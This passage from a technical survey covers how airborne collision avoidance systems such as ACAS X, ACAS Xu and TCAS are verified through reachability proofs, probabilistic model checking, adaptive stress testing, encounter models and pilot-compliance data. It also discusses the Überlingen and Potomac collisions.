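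The method failed under two other changes. When the two aircraft had equal speeds, over-approximation let the intruder get closer to own aircraft than it really could, until an NMAC became reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer also note that, as described in the previous section, no proof is possible against an intruder at least as agile as own aircraft. The second change added a position error of up to 5% of the range. ReluVal took about a hundred times longer, and in many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis had to allow for endless reversals. Limiting reversals repaired the vertical proof and might repair this one, but Julian and Kochenderfer only suggest it.

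They also examined how late the system may begin to act, for instance because it was avoiding another aircraft. The proof held when every intruder started outside a circle reaching 11,600 ft ahead of the system's own aircraft and 2,000 ft behind it. It failed for a circle reaching only 10,000 ft ahead.

### When a proof fails

A failed proof can mean that the real system can reach an NMAC, or only that the cells are too coarse. In the drone study of Irfan and colleagues, for example, the own aircraft flew at 186 ft/s and the intruder flew at 142 ft/s without turning. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million it proved a separation of at least 1,000 ft for the same networks and the same motion.

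Julian and Kochenderfer measured this effect on a textbook problem, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. They disturbed the engine's force by up to $w$ and proved by reachability analysis that the car always reaches the top for $w$ up to 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with the least favourable disturbance, the car reached the top for every $w$ below 0.5. The simulations may have missed a starting state from which the car fails, so the true limit could be lower than 0.5, but the proof probably covers only some of the disturbances the controller can withstand.

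Irfan and colleagues applied the same analysis to the drone table and to the networks that imitate it. The entries below are the horizontal separations they could prove, in feet, and anything under 500 ft is a failed proof:

| Range of turn rates around the assumed value | Network, any starting position | Table, any starting position | Network, start at the same altitude and maximum range | Table, start at the same altitude and maximum range |
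|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| ±0.1°/s | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| ±0.2°/s | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| ±0.3°/s | – | – | 993 | 541 |
| ±0.4°/s | – | – | 922 | 485 |
| ±0.5°/s | – | – | 820 | 460 |

At ±0.1°/s, the network is proven safe from any starting position, but the table it was trained on is not. The two disagree in more than 5% of the table's states. A safety net, which forces the network to agree exactly with the table, could therefore invalidate the network's closed-loop proof. This result does not show that the network is safer in reality, since over-approximation may affect the table more.

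The proofs are easier in the last two columns because the intruder cannot start directly above or below own aircraft, where little horizontal distance is available. All the figures are for one of the table's 72 speed pairs, which combine 6 speeds for own aircraft with 12 for the intruder. In the pair that Irfan and colleagues chose, the drone is faster.

### Testing each advisory against a safe region

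A closed-loop claim can also be proved without cells. Julian and colleagues used the safeable regions from the previous section, in which later advisories can still prevent an NMAC. If the network selects a safeable advisory whenever one exists, own aircraft avoids every intruder that starts in a safeable region. The closed-loop claim therefore reduces to property claims, which Reluplex can check without simulating motion.

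Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so Julian and colleagues drew the regions with straight edges, always enlarging the unsafe side. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 (9.4%) produced a counterexample, meaning a state where the network's advisory was unsafe although a safeable one existed. In 2,605 of these, the advisory was "clear of conflict". Some counterexamples showed a real weakness, with the network giving no alert although the intruder was close and a collision was imminent.

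The straight segments did not cause the counterexamples. Julian and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds long, enlarging the unsafe region in some runs and shrinking it in others, and found 1,476 counterexamples every time. Many arose because the region where only a climb is safeable and the region where only a descent is safeable touch at a single point. The network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, and no trained network can be that precise. Julian and colleagues suggested using only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave the network some room to switch.

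Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer took this approach further in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). They start from a control rule already proved safe in the logic that KeYmaera X uses, and derive from it a condition that every network output must meet. Because this condition may be nonlinear, they first check the network against linear approximations of it, which existing programs can handle. They then use exact nonlinear reasoning to discard any counterexample regions that are only products of the approximation. If the network passes, the rule's safety proof also applies to the network, with no time limit. Vertical collision avoidance networks passed in some scenarios, and in the others the method listed every region with an unsafe advisory. The guarantee depends on the assumptions about the intruder in the original proof, so if that proof covers only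 an intruder with a constant vertical rate, the network's guarantee has the same limit.

### Proved scenarios and real collisions

The 45 ACAS Xu networks are harder to analyse than VerticalCAS because turning aircraft move nonlinearly and need more variables to describe. In 2021, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues defined ten closed-loop scenarios for them, including a head-on approach, two tail chases and several converging courses. They analysed each with two programs, NNV and nnenum. Both programs track flat-sided sets of states rather than fixed cells, and split a set when the network could give more than one advisory.

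Both programs showed all ten scenarios to be safe. In most of the NNV runs, the own aircraft's starting position could vary by 100 ft in each direction. In the nnenum runs, it could vary by 5,000 ft along one axis and 200 ft along the other, an area 100 times larger. But the intruder had one starting point, one speed and one constant turn rate in each scenario, so every proof covers a single intruder path. The scenarios also used only the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude.

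Bak and Tran, who had both worked on the ten scenarios, then looked for failures elsewhere. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), they report encounters in which the networks allow a collision. They rounded the states to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. If the search reached a possible starting state, the rounding could be responsible, so they refined the grid until they either proved that no possible starting state leads to a collision or found a collision that the original networks also allowed.

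The analysis that found these collisions assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance, ideal turns and an intruder that only flies straight, all of which favour the system. Real aircraft fly straight most of the time, so the collisions do not depend on an unrealistic intruder. Allowing the intruder to turn would not remove them, because it could still fly straight. The collisions do not contradict the ten proofs, which cover other encounters. They concern networks from an early prototype, not the published ACAS Xu standard.

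A counterexample does have to pass an exact check. Earlier VNN-COMP rules accepted counterexamples within a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as right. Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, the organisers run the original network on the submitted input. If the input or output misses the stated conditions by even a small amount, the counterexample cannot overturn another program's proof.

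Christensen and colleagues still cite the 2019 analysis for the closed-loop safety of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Work on other vehicles has meanwhile moved towards certificates, which are functions of the state that must change in a prescribed way at every step, so that checking one step covers all later ones. One benchmark in the 2026 competition requires such a proof of stability for a network that controls a small quadrotor drone. A second network approximates the drone's laws of motion so that the programs can handle the problem. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation, and its value for the real drone depends on how accurate the approximation is.

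## Probabilistic model checking and automated search for failures

Reachability analysis checks whether an NMAC is possible. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of an NMAC, using a model simple enough to analyse exhaustively. Automated search can test the actual avoidance software in a detailed simulator, but not exhaustively.

### Computing the probability of an event

An MDP leaves the choice of advisory open. Once a policy $\pi$ fixes that choice in every state, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain with transition probabilities

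$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \Pr(s' \mid s, \pi(s)).$$

The analyst then describes an event in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In one such logic, PCTL, the expression $P_{=?}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{NMAC}]$ stands for the probability that an NMAC occurs at some point. According to the manual for PRISM, a widely used model checker, the user supplies a precise model and the properties to check, and PRISM analyses the model automatically.

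For an NMAC, the calculation is the one Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used for their risk maps. Temporal logic extends it to more complicated events, such as an alert that stops and starts again. The result includes every path in the model, even those too rare to appear in a simulated sample.

### Checks on a rebuilt ACAS X

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied the method to the early version of ACAS X that they had rebuilt. Its coarsest model had 4.8 million states. PRISM could load a simplified version but had produced no result after ten minutes, so they stopped the analysis and wrote their own program. At each step it stores only the values for the previous second, which cuts memory use to one-fortieth.

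The encounters began 40 seconds before the aircraft lost horizontal separation, and most would have ended close to a collision if neither aircraft had changed its vertical rate. The highest NMAC probability from any starting state was $6.92 \times 10^{-4}$. Most of these NMACs involved a late pilot response. When the pilot always responded at once, the highest probability fell to $2.30 \times 10^{-8}$.

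The second figure is probably too low for a pilot who always responds immediately. In the model, a pilot responds immediately to a first advisory with probability 1/6 and to a stronger or reversed one with probability 1/5. Conditioning on immediate responses therefore discards most encounters with an advisory, keeps all those without one, and gives very little weight to encounters that need several advisories.

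The program also produced the most likely paths to an NMAC with a punctual pilot. In one, own aircraft starts 1,000 ft below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 ft/min, while the intruder descends at 250 ft/min. At these rates, own aircraft would end up about 830 ft above the intruder, so the policy does not alert. With 22 seconds left, the intruder starts to climb, and the gap closes more slowly than expected. Seven seconds later, own aircraft is only 50 ft above the intruder. The policy advises a descent and strengthens the advisory after one second, but the intruder's climb now begins to weaken. The two vertical rates are too similar to separate the aircraft, and an NMAC occurs.

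Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that even the most likely failure required complex behaviour from the intruder, which had to increase its climb rate and then reduce it. But an aircraft also does this when it climbs to a new altitude and levels off. The model gives this manoeuvre a low probability because it treats the intruder's accelerations as white noise, so each is independent of the last. An upward acceleration has a probability of 1/6 at each step, so six in a row have a probability of about 1 in 47,000.

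Two other checks found undesirable behaviour that did not depend on an unusual intruder:

- **No advisory before a likely NMAC.** If both aircraft are level, less than 100 ft apart vertically and within about 12 seconds of losing horizontal separation, the policy does not alert. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute this to the costs used in planning. The probability of reaching any such situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state.
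- **Split advisories.** In one encounter, the policy advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew the advice, and a second later advised a descent. A direct reversal carries a penalty. Withdrawing an advisory earns a small reward, and the penalty for a new alert minus this reward is less than the penalty for a reversal. The policy may therefore have split the advisory because it was cheaper.

### A finer grid with the same laws of motion

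Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also checked the policy on finer grids than the one used to compute it. They compared it with a policy computed on a finer grid, and simulated both without any grid:

| Policy | NMACs per 10,000 encounters, grid of 41 × 41 × 41 | NMACs per 10,000, grid of 101 × 101 × 201 | NMACs per 10,000, simulation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 21 points per variable | 4.85 | 2.90 | 2.48–2.58 |
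| Finer, 41 points per variable | 4.19 | 2.31 | 2.06–2.16 |

The coarser check gives a risk estimate nearly double that found in simulation, and the finest grid still overstates the risk by about 15% for the original policy. Model checking is exact for the Markov chain on the grid, but only approximate for the continuous motion that the chain represents. The error was conservative in these tests, although von Essen and Giannakopoulou do not claim that it always will be.

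With the original penalties, policies computed on finer grids alerted less and had more NMACs. Their expected cost was lower because the extra precision allowed them to avoid alerts. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore set targets for NMACs, alerts and reversals, and searched for penalties that would meet them. This search produced the finer policy in the table. On the 41-point grid it was better than the original in every respect, but on the finest grid it alerted slightly more often. Refining altitude helped much more than refining vertical rates.

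### Why a policy can pass a check on a false model

The program allowed other models of motion, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou varied only the resolution in these experiments, and their simulations used the same white-noise acceleration as the planning model.

The earlier level-off example shows why this matters. One intruder in ten levels off, but the white-noise model gives the manoeuvre a probability of only 0.0001. Suppose a level-off causes an NMAC unless the system has already alerted, an alert always prevents the NMAC, and the penalty for an alert is 0.01:

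| Source of the probabilities | Expected cost without an alert | Expected cost with an alert | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | 0.0001 | 0.01 | No alert |
| Real traffic | 0.1 | 0.01 | Alert |

The optimal policy for the planning model is not to alert. A model checker that uses the same model gives an NMAC probability of exactly 0.0001, as the designers expected, but the true probability is 0.1. A finer grid or a more thorough check would not change the answer, because the optimiser and the checker use the same wrong transition probabilities. Their agreement is evidence that the computer solved the model correctly. Model checking can still expose grid errors, badly chosen penalties and events that the cost function omits, such as split advisories.

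A second model can expose a false assumption in the first if it does not share that assumption. In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) modelled aircraft flight and ACAS X together as a Markov chain. For every state, they computed the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and of undesirable advisory sequences, along with the most likely path to each. They used this exhaustive check to find suspicious encounters, and more detailed simulations of the full system to test whether those encounters were real. The simulations confirmed many of their observations.

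Classical verification algorithms often rely on a precise model, such as a Markov chain or an MDP (Badings, 2025). The interval methods described earlier relax this requirement and give an upper limit on the risk, but in the level-off example that limit is still far too low when the intervals are narrow.

### Letting a search choose the disturbances

Direct simulation can use a detailed model of the intruder but wastes most of its runs on encounters that end safely. In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, proposed a search that learns from each run how to bring the next one closer to an NMAC. The method, adaptive stress testing, treats the simulator as a black box. It can start an encounter, advance it by one second and read a few outputs, but it does not need access to the internal state of the avoidance software. For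 ACAS X, it works as follows:

1. An encounter model generates the starting positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft. These stay fixed throughout one search.
2. For each second, the search selects a seed for the simulator's random number generator. The seed determines how the pilots change their speed, turn rate and vertical rate when they are not following an advisory.
3. The simulator advances by one second. It returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether an NMAC has occurred, and how close the aircraft have come.
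4. When the encounter ends, the search adds up the rewards and updates its estimate of how promising each earlier choice was.
5. The next run favours promising choices but sometimes tries others. After a fixed number of runs, the search returns the path with the highest total reward, and the stored seeds reproduce it exactly.

Step 5 uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as

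$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in an NMAC,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{in every earlier second.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. The distance penalty guides the search before it has found an NMAC. If $R_E$ exceeds $-d$ by enough, any NMAC scores higher than a near miss. The logarithms then favour likely paths, because their sum is the logarithm of the product of the densities. For example, the search ranks a path that needs one event of probability 0.01, which scores −4.6, above a path that needs three independent events of probability 0.1, which scores −6.9.

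### Failures found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype that the FAA supplied as compiled software. The pilots' intended flight paths came from the radar-based encounter model, not from the ACAS X planning model, so the test avoided the circularity described above. Every aircraft carried ACAS X and had perfect sensors. The pilots complied fully with advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three.

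The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of 100 starting points with two aircraft, using 2,000 runs per point, and from 25 of 100 with three aircraft, using 1,000 runs per point. These percentages do not estimate risk, because the starting points made a collision more likely and the search looked for the worst disturbances. With the same computing time, direct sampling found no NMACs in the two-aircraft encounters.

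Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory but before the pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards an intruder that was now above.
- One aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate, which sharply reduced the time left to respond.
- During the response delay, a pilot manoeuvred strongly in the direction opposite to the advisory.
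- Two level aircraft were about to pass safely when one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other.
- Three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages, and all were told to hold the same vertical rate.
- One aircraft was caught between an intruder below and another descending from above.

Most NMACs had several contributing causes. In the first altitude-crossing example, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and one had changed its vertical rate twice before the advisory. The developers already knew about the problem with conflicting messages, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. Lee and colleagues' search found it without being set up to look for it.

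### Failures that one system has and the other avoids

In 2018, Lee and colleagues extended the method to compare a later ACAS X prototype with TCAS. Two simulators, one for each system, run in parallel with the same seeds. The reward increases if the first system has an NMAC and decreases if the second does, so the search looks for encounters that only the second system resolves. Once the advisories differ, the aircraft may follow different paths in the two simulators.

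Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting points in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each:

| System that fails | System that succeeds | NMACs among 27,000 paths | Starting points that led to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Comparing the number of starting points is probably fairer, because several of the ten paths from one start may be variations of the same failure. Neither count measures how often the systems fail in service, which Lee and colleagues estimate with conventional simulations. In three large sets of encounters, ACAS X reduced the NMAC probability by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS.

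In one encounter that ends in an NMAC only with ACAS X, both aircraft have vertical rates of more than 70 ft/s and are converging in altitude. The intruder turns away from own aircraft, then towards it eight seconds into the encounter. Shortly afterwards, ACAS X advises both pilots to level off. At 70 ft/s, each aircraft covers another 350 ft during the five-second delay and about 300 ft more while levelling off at 0.25 g. Together they need about 1,300 ft of vertical separation to avoid crossing, but they have less. After they cross, ACAS X strengthens each advisory in its original direction, which brings the aircraft back together and leads to the NMAC at 40 seconds. TCAS issues no advisory, and the aircraft pass without an NMAC.

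Many of the other ACAS X failures involved an aircraft that turned while climbing or descending very fast. A planning model that treats horizontal and vertical motion as independent leaves out this combination. However, the search does not identify the cause of a failure. Lee and colleagues point to the pilot's delay and to ACAS X alerting later to avoid unnecessary alerts. The TCAS failures more often involved reversals. In one TCAS failure, delayed responses to successive advisories made the aircraft cross in altitude three times.

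### How likely is the "most likely" failure?

In these studies, the likelihood of a path is a product of probability densities, not the probability that the encounter happens. It leaves out the probability of the starting point, so an encounter that starts with an unusual combination of speeds can score high if the aircraft simply continue as they began. One ACAS X failure had a density of $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, far higher than the $1.7 \times 10^{-19}$ of the encounter above, but Lee and colleagues call it very rare in operation because the intruder turns while climbing at more than 80 ft/s.

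The ranking also depends on what the simulator includes. Pilots normally receive a traffic alert before the first advisory, which makes sudden manoeuvres towards a nearby aircraft less likely. The simulator omits this effect, so Lee and colleagues consider failures involving such manoeuvres even rarer than their scores suggest. If the encounter model underestimates how often pilots level off, the search will rank a level-off failure too low or miss it. The search cannot find an NMAC caused by a pilot who never responds, because every simulated pilot complies.

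When a search finds no NMAC, as happened for 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starting points, there may be none to find or the search may have been too short. The rule given earlier for bounding the NMAC probability after a sample without failures does not apply here, because it requires independent random runs. Adaptive stress testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose each new one, so its runs are neither independent nor representative of the encounter model.

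## What recorded flights and accidents show about the assumptions

Adaptive stress testing ranks failures using an encounter model's probabilities, which come from radar tracks. Most of the risk ratios reported so far depend on such a model too. Recorded flights and accidents can also be used to test designers' assumptions about intruders and pilots directly.

### From radar tracks to an encounter model

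The first encounter models, which the US research organisation MITRE developed in the 1980s, covered only vertical motion. They used 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites, according to Kochenderfer (2009). Later models added horizontal motion but allowed each aircraft only one period of acceleration, so an aircraft could level off but not then start another climb. Lincoln Laboratory's model removed that limit and used 427,367 encounters from 134 sites.

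Kochenderfer (2008) describes how the laboratory built it. Analysts first extract the features of each encounter from the radar data, such as speeds, turn rates and vertical rates. They then fit a Bayesian network, which breaks one large probability distribution into smaller ones:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(x_i)$ stands for the variables on which $x_i$ directly depends. For the next vertical rate or turn rate, these variables include its current value.

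The analysts must also decide which variables depend on which. Kochenderfer used Bayesian model selection, which favours the structure that makes the recorded data most probable and penalises links the data do not support. For example, a link between turn rate and vertical rate would be evidence against planning models that treat horizontal and vertical motion as independent.

The probabilities themselves come from counting. Suppose a certain combination of conditions occurs $N$ times in the data, and the next vertical rate falls into interval $k$ in $N_k$ of those cases. With $m$ possible intervals, a standard Bayesian estimate is

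$$P(k) = \frac{N_k + \alpha}{N + m\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps unobserved outcomes possible. In an invented example with seven intervals and $\alpha = 1$, 10,000 observations of a steady climb, 100 of them followed by level flight, give a level-off probability of about 1%. With only three observations and no level-off, the same formula gives 10%. Where data are scarce, the analyst's choice of $\alpha$ therefore largely determines how the simulated aircraft behave.

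Unlike white noise, such a network can make an aircraft in a steady climb more likely to level off than to slow its climb slightly. But pilots level off at the altitudes controllers assign, and a network without a variable for the assigned altitude generates level-offs at arbitrary heights, including some at the other aircraft's altitude.

Lincoln Laboratory built separate models for different kinds of traffic:

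- The correlated model applies when both aircraft have a transponder, the radio device that answers radar signals, and at least one is in contact with air traffic control (MIT Lincoln Laboratory). A controller may intervene, so the model draws the features of the two aircraft jointly.
- The uncorrelated model applies when the intruder has no transponder, or when both aircraft transmit the general US code for visual flight. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* used data from more than 120 sensors, and a later version used over 200 radars. The model generates the two paths independently.
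- Nine further models cover gliders, balloons, ultralights and airships. Edwards (2009) reports that they draw on more than 96,000 tracks.

### Level-offs, changed advisories and third aircraft

An encounter model has no single overall rate of turns or level-offs, because their probabilities vary with the conditions in the network. But alerts in service show that intruders often do not continue in a straight line. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes a known problem with aircraft that level off 1,000 ft above or below other traffic. TCAS detects the high vertical rate and may issue an advisory to the level aircraft, even though the other aircraft is about to level off. Changes to TCAS have reduced these alerts but not eliminated them.

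An aircraft climbing at 2,000 ft/min covers 1,000 ft in 30 seconds. If it is about to level off 1,000 ft below own aircraft, a straight-line forecast still has it reaching own aircraft's altitude in 30 seconds. TCAS alerts at between 15 and 35 seconds, depending on altitude, according to Stroeve in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. At high altitudes, the advisory can therefore come before a routine level-off. The straight-line assumption causes an unnecessary alert in this case, but in the simulated encounter of 2010 an unexpected level-off led to an NMAC.

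*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives figures for two other assumptions. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, collected 12 months of radar data for it from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. Transponders report each advisory to the ground, so the study could identify them without relying on pilots' reports. The data covered nine million flight hours and more than a million encounters, of which 1,084 led to an advisory.

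Only one aircraft received an advisory in 912 of these encounters (84%), and both did in the other 172. A planning model in which the intruder follows no advisory therefore fits most recorded cases, although the intruder's pilot may still have reacted to a controller or to seeing the other aircraft. None of the encounters involved several threats at once. If the encounters were independent, the true share of multiple-threat encounters could still be as high as about 1 in 360, at 95% confidence. The data support treating additional intruders as rare but cannot show how well TCAS handles them.

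The first advisory later changed in 169 cases, about one in seven. Some changes weakened the advisory once separation was sufficient, while others strengthened or reversed it. A minority of recorded encounters therefore required a strengthened or reversed advisory, which the 2010 policy could not issue.

### Traffic that the tracks under-represent

Radar needs a line of sight, so terrain and buildings hide some low-flying aircraft. A model fitted to the remaining tracks may contain too little low-altitude traffic. Unlike aircraft at cruising height, aircraft near the ground turn to line up with runways, slow down for landing and follow rivers or roads.

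The gap in recorded data is larger for drones. Stroeve notes that radar data on encounters with unmanned aircraft were too scarce to fit a model, so the developers of ACAS Xu also used models of encounters between manned aircraft. But a small drone may hover, turn within a few metres or fly a survey pattern, and a model fitted to airliners and light aircraft gives these manoeuvres little or no probability. New air taxis have the same problem, because nobody can record how they fly in ordinary traffic before they enter service.

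Data from equipped aircraft also include the effects of the existing system. If TCAS advises a climb and the pilot complies, the track shows a manoeuvre that would not have occurred without TCAS. Analysts can remove manoeuvres that follow a recorded advisory, but must then estimate what the aircraft would have done instead.

### How pilots respond to advisories

Kuchar and Drumm, whose results Kochenderfer and colleagues quote, compared pilot responses recorded in the Boston area in 2005 and 2006 with the response that TCAS assumes. Only 13% of responses met the assumption. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or weaker than assumed, and 24% were in the opposite direction.

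Fortune (2015) reported a Eurocontrol study of more than 800 flights in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action. The figure was 36% for follow-up advisories, which a system issues to correct its earlier forecast. A policy that relies on strengthening or reversing an earlier advisory therefore depends on the responses that pilots most often get wrong.

The larger radar study found lower compliance. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, classified 38% of advisories as followed. For 58%, pilots either did not follow the advisory or manoeuvred in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), puts the share of opposite manoeuvres in the same study at 34%. With 1,176 advisories analysed, the sampling error is about three percentage points.

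The study's measure of compliance matters more. Its main results depend on the vertical rate eight seconds after the advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski point out that a pilot in level flight who responds exactly as TCAS assumes needs 8.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 ft/min (five to react and 3.1 to accelerate). If the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft/min when told to descend, the same response takes about 11.2 seconds. An eight-second test without a margin can therefore fail a pilot who responds exactly as assumed.

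Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. The 12-second sample is smaller because only 1,004 advisories lasted that long. Excluding the shorter ones may make pilots look worse, since a prompt response can end a conflict early.

Michalski and Drozdowski added a method that allows for the initial vertical rate, reaction time and acceleration limits, but it did not remove the problem. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with climb and descend advisories was no more than 30%, whatever their duration, and that the rate of opposite reactions was as high as 22%. About half the pilots did not reach the required vertical rate, even with a generous margin.

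Radar introduces its own errors. The tracking software updates every four seconds, so an advisory may have started up to four seconds before the recorded time, giving the pilot longer to respond than the analysis assumes. The software also estimates altitudes and vertical rates, sometimes inaccurately. Flight recorder data would settle many of these cases, but *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that they are generally unavailable for logistic, commercial and legal reasons. Its conclusion that compliance is low is probably still right, because the Boston data show much the same pattern, though the exact percentages are less certain.

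The study did not investigate why pilots fail to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary, while others may have misread an instruction they rarely receive. The data contain one initial advisory per 7,200 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. Airline crews generally complied better than crews of cargo, military and business aircraft.

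Correct responses increased the vertical separation at closest approach, and incorrect ones reduced it. In Stroeve's simulations, the results depended much more on pilot performance than on whether the system was TCAS II or ACAS Xa. Even the planning models with random delays leave out opposite manoeuvres, which on these figures are a fifth to a third of responses.

An advisory also requires working equipment. On average, 122 flights a day in the same European airspace operated with TCAS out of service. Other flights had it set to give only traffic alerts (officially called traffic advisories), which warn of a nearby aircraft without telling the pilot how to manoeuvre.

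### No service record for ACAS Xa

All these responses were to TCAS. The ACAS Xa standard dates from 2018, but the NTSB reported in January 2026 that no operational system had been deployed. Until March 2025, European rules did not accept ACAS Xa, so Boeing and Airbus would not install it. Airlines still don't have to switch. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely.

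The published benefits of ACAS Xa therefore come from simulation. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS. The simulations used sets of real encounters, so their starting situations are realistic. But once ACAS Xa issues a different advisory from TCAS, both aircraft may leave their recorded paths, and the rest of the simulation depends on the models of the pilots and aircraft.

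Flight and accident records can show that an assumption is false and, with enough cases, how often it fails, but not how a system that was not on board would have changed an encounter. For ACAS Xa, outsiders have difficulty even comparing the assumptions with recorded behaviour, because the published standard omits the decision process and cost function used to compute its tables, as Stroeve points out.

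### Überlingen: a crew that did not follow its advisory

In July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both carried TCAS, which does not use a policy computed from an MDP. A controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. TCAS then advised them to climb and advised the Boeing crew to descend. The Tupolev crew continued to follow the controller, so both aircraft descended.

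The advisories were compatible, so the coordination between the two TCAS units had worked, but the assumption that both crews would follow them was false. The Boeing crew followed theirs, and the aircraft still collided because the Boeing's safety also depended on the other crew. A theorem that assumes both crews comply does not cover this encounter, however accurately it models the aircraft's motion.

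A similar conflict had occurred over Japan the year before, when the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS. Late evasive action prevented a collision with a DC-10. According to FlightGlobal, the two aircraft carried 677 people.

Two such events show that crews sometimes follow a controller's instruction that contradicts TCAS, but they are too few to show how often this happens. The radar studies give a rough frequency for opposite manoeuvres, whatever their cause. If each of two pilots independently has a 22% chance of manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, exactly one of them will do so in 34% of encounters where both receive one. Few of these encounters become accidents, because most aircraft that trigger an advisory would have missed each other anyway.

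At the NTSB's 2025 hearing on the Potomac collision, Wes Olson of Lincoln Laboratory said that ACAS X could better handle unexpected manoeuvres by an aircraft in conflict. FlightGlobal suggests that this might have been a crucial advantage in the 2001 near miss over Japan. The earlier simulations make this plausible, but the recorded flight paths cannot confirm it, because the crews might have acted differently under ACAS X. At Überlingen, for example, ACAS X might have reversed the Boeing's advisory and the Tupolev crew might then have started to follow their own, so that both aircraft climbed.

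### The Potomac: an encounter outside the system's range

On 29 January 2025, a CRJ700 regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The jet carried TCAS II version 7.0, and the helicopter had no collision avoidance system. As at Überlingen, neither aircraft used a policy computed from an MDP.

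About 20 seconds before the collision, TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic alert, but airlines instruct crews not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. TCAS never issued an advisory because it suppresses all advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 ft above the ground. The NTSB found that TCAS had worked as designed but was ineffective because of its alerting criteria and altitude limits.

Wagner (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that designers chose the limits to avoid nuisance alerts. Aircraft waiting on the ground had triggered advisories in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes such alerts easier to avoid, but the limits have not changed.

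ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits. According to Stroeve, it applies some low-altitude restrictions as extra costs in flight, after looking up the precomputed costs in its table. Even if the table is correct, a check of the table alone can therefore find a suitable advisory in a state where the complete system would issue none.

Landing on runway 33 also violates the usual assumptions of constant speed, a straight path and independent horizontal and vertical motion, because pilots turn onto the final approach while descending and slowing down. These errors were not why the system issued no advisory, since the altitude limit had already ruled one out, but they would matter if the limit were lower.

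### What the Potomac simulations assumed

Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment and altitude limits. Some runs started from radar positions recorded every 4.7 seconds, others from a more accurate reconstruction with one position per second. Each condition had at least 100 runs with different surveillance errors. The NTSB reports these reductions in NMAC risk:

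| Equipment in the simulation | Altitude limits | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II in the jet | Advisories allowed down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet | Advisories allowed down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| Draft ACAS Xr in the helicopter, TCAS II in the jet | No change to the jet's limits | More than 50% |

With its present limits, ACAS Xa would have given a traffic alert about eight seconds earlier than TCAS but no advisory. The earlier alert could not change the outcome in the simulation, because the simulated pilots did not manoeuvre on traffic alerts. Most of the improvement in the first two rows comes from lowering the limit, since TCAS alone achieved more than 65%, and the newer logic added a smaller but substantial gain.

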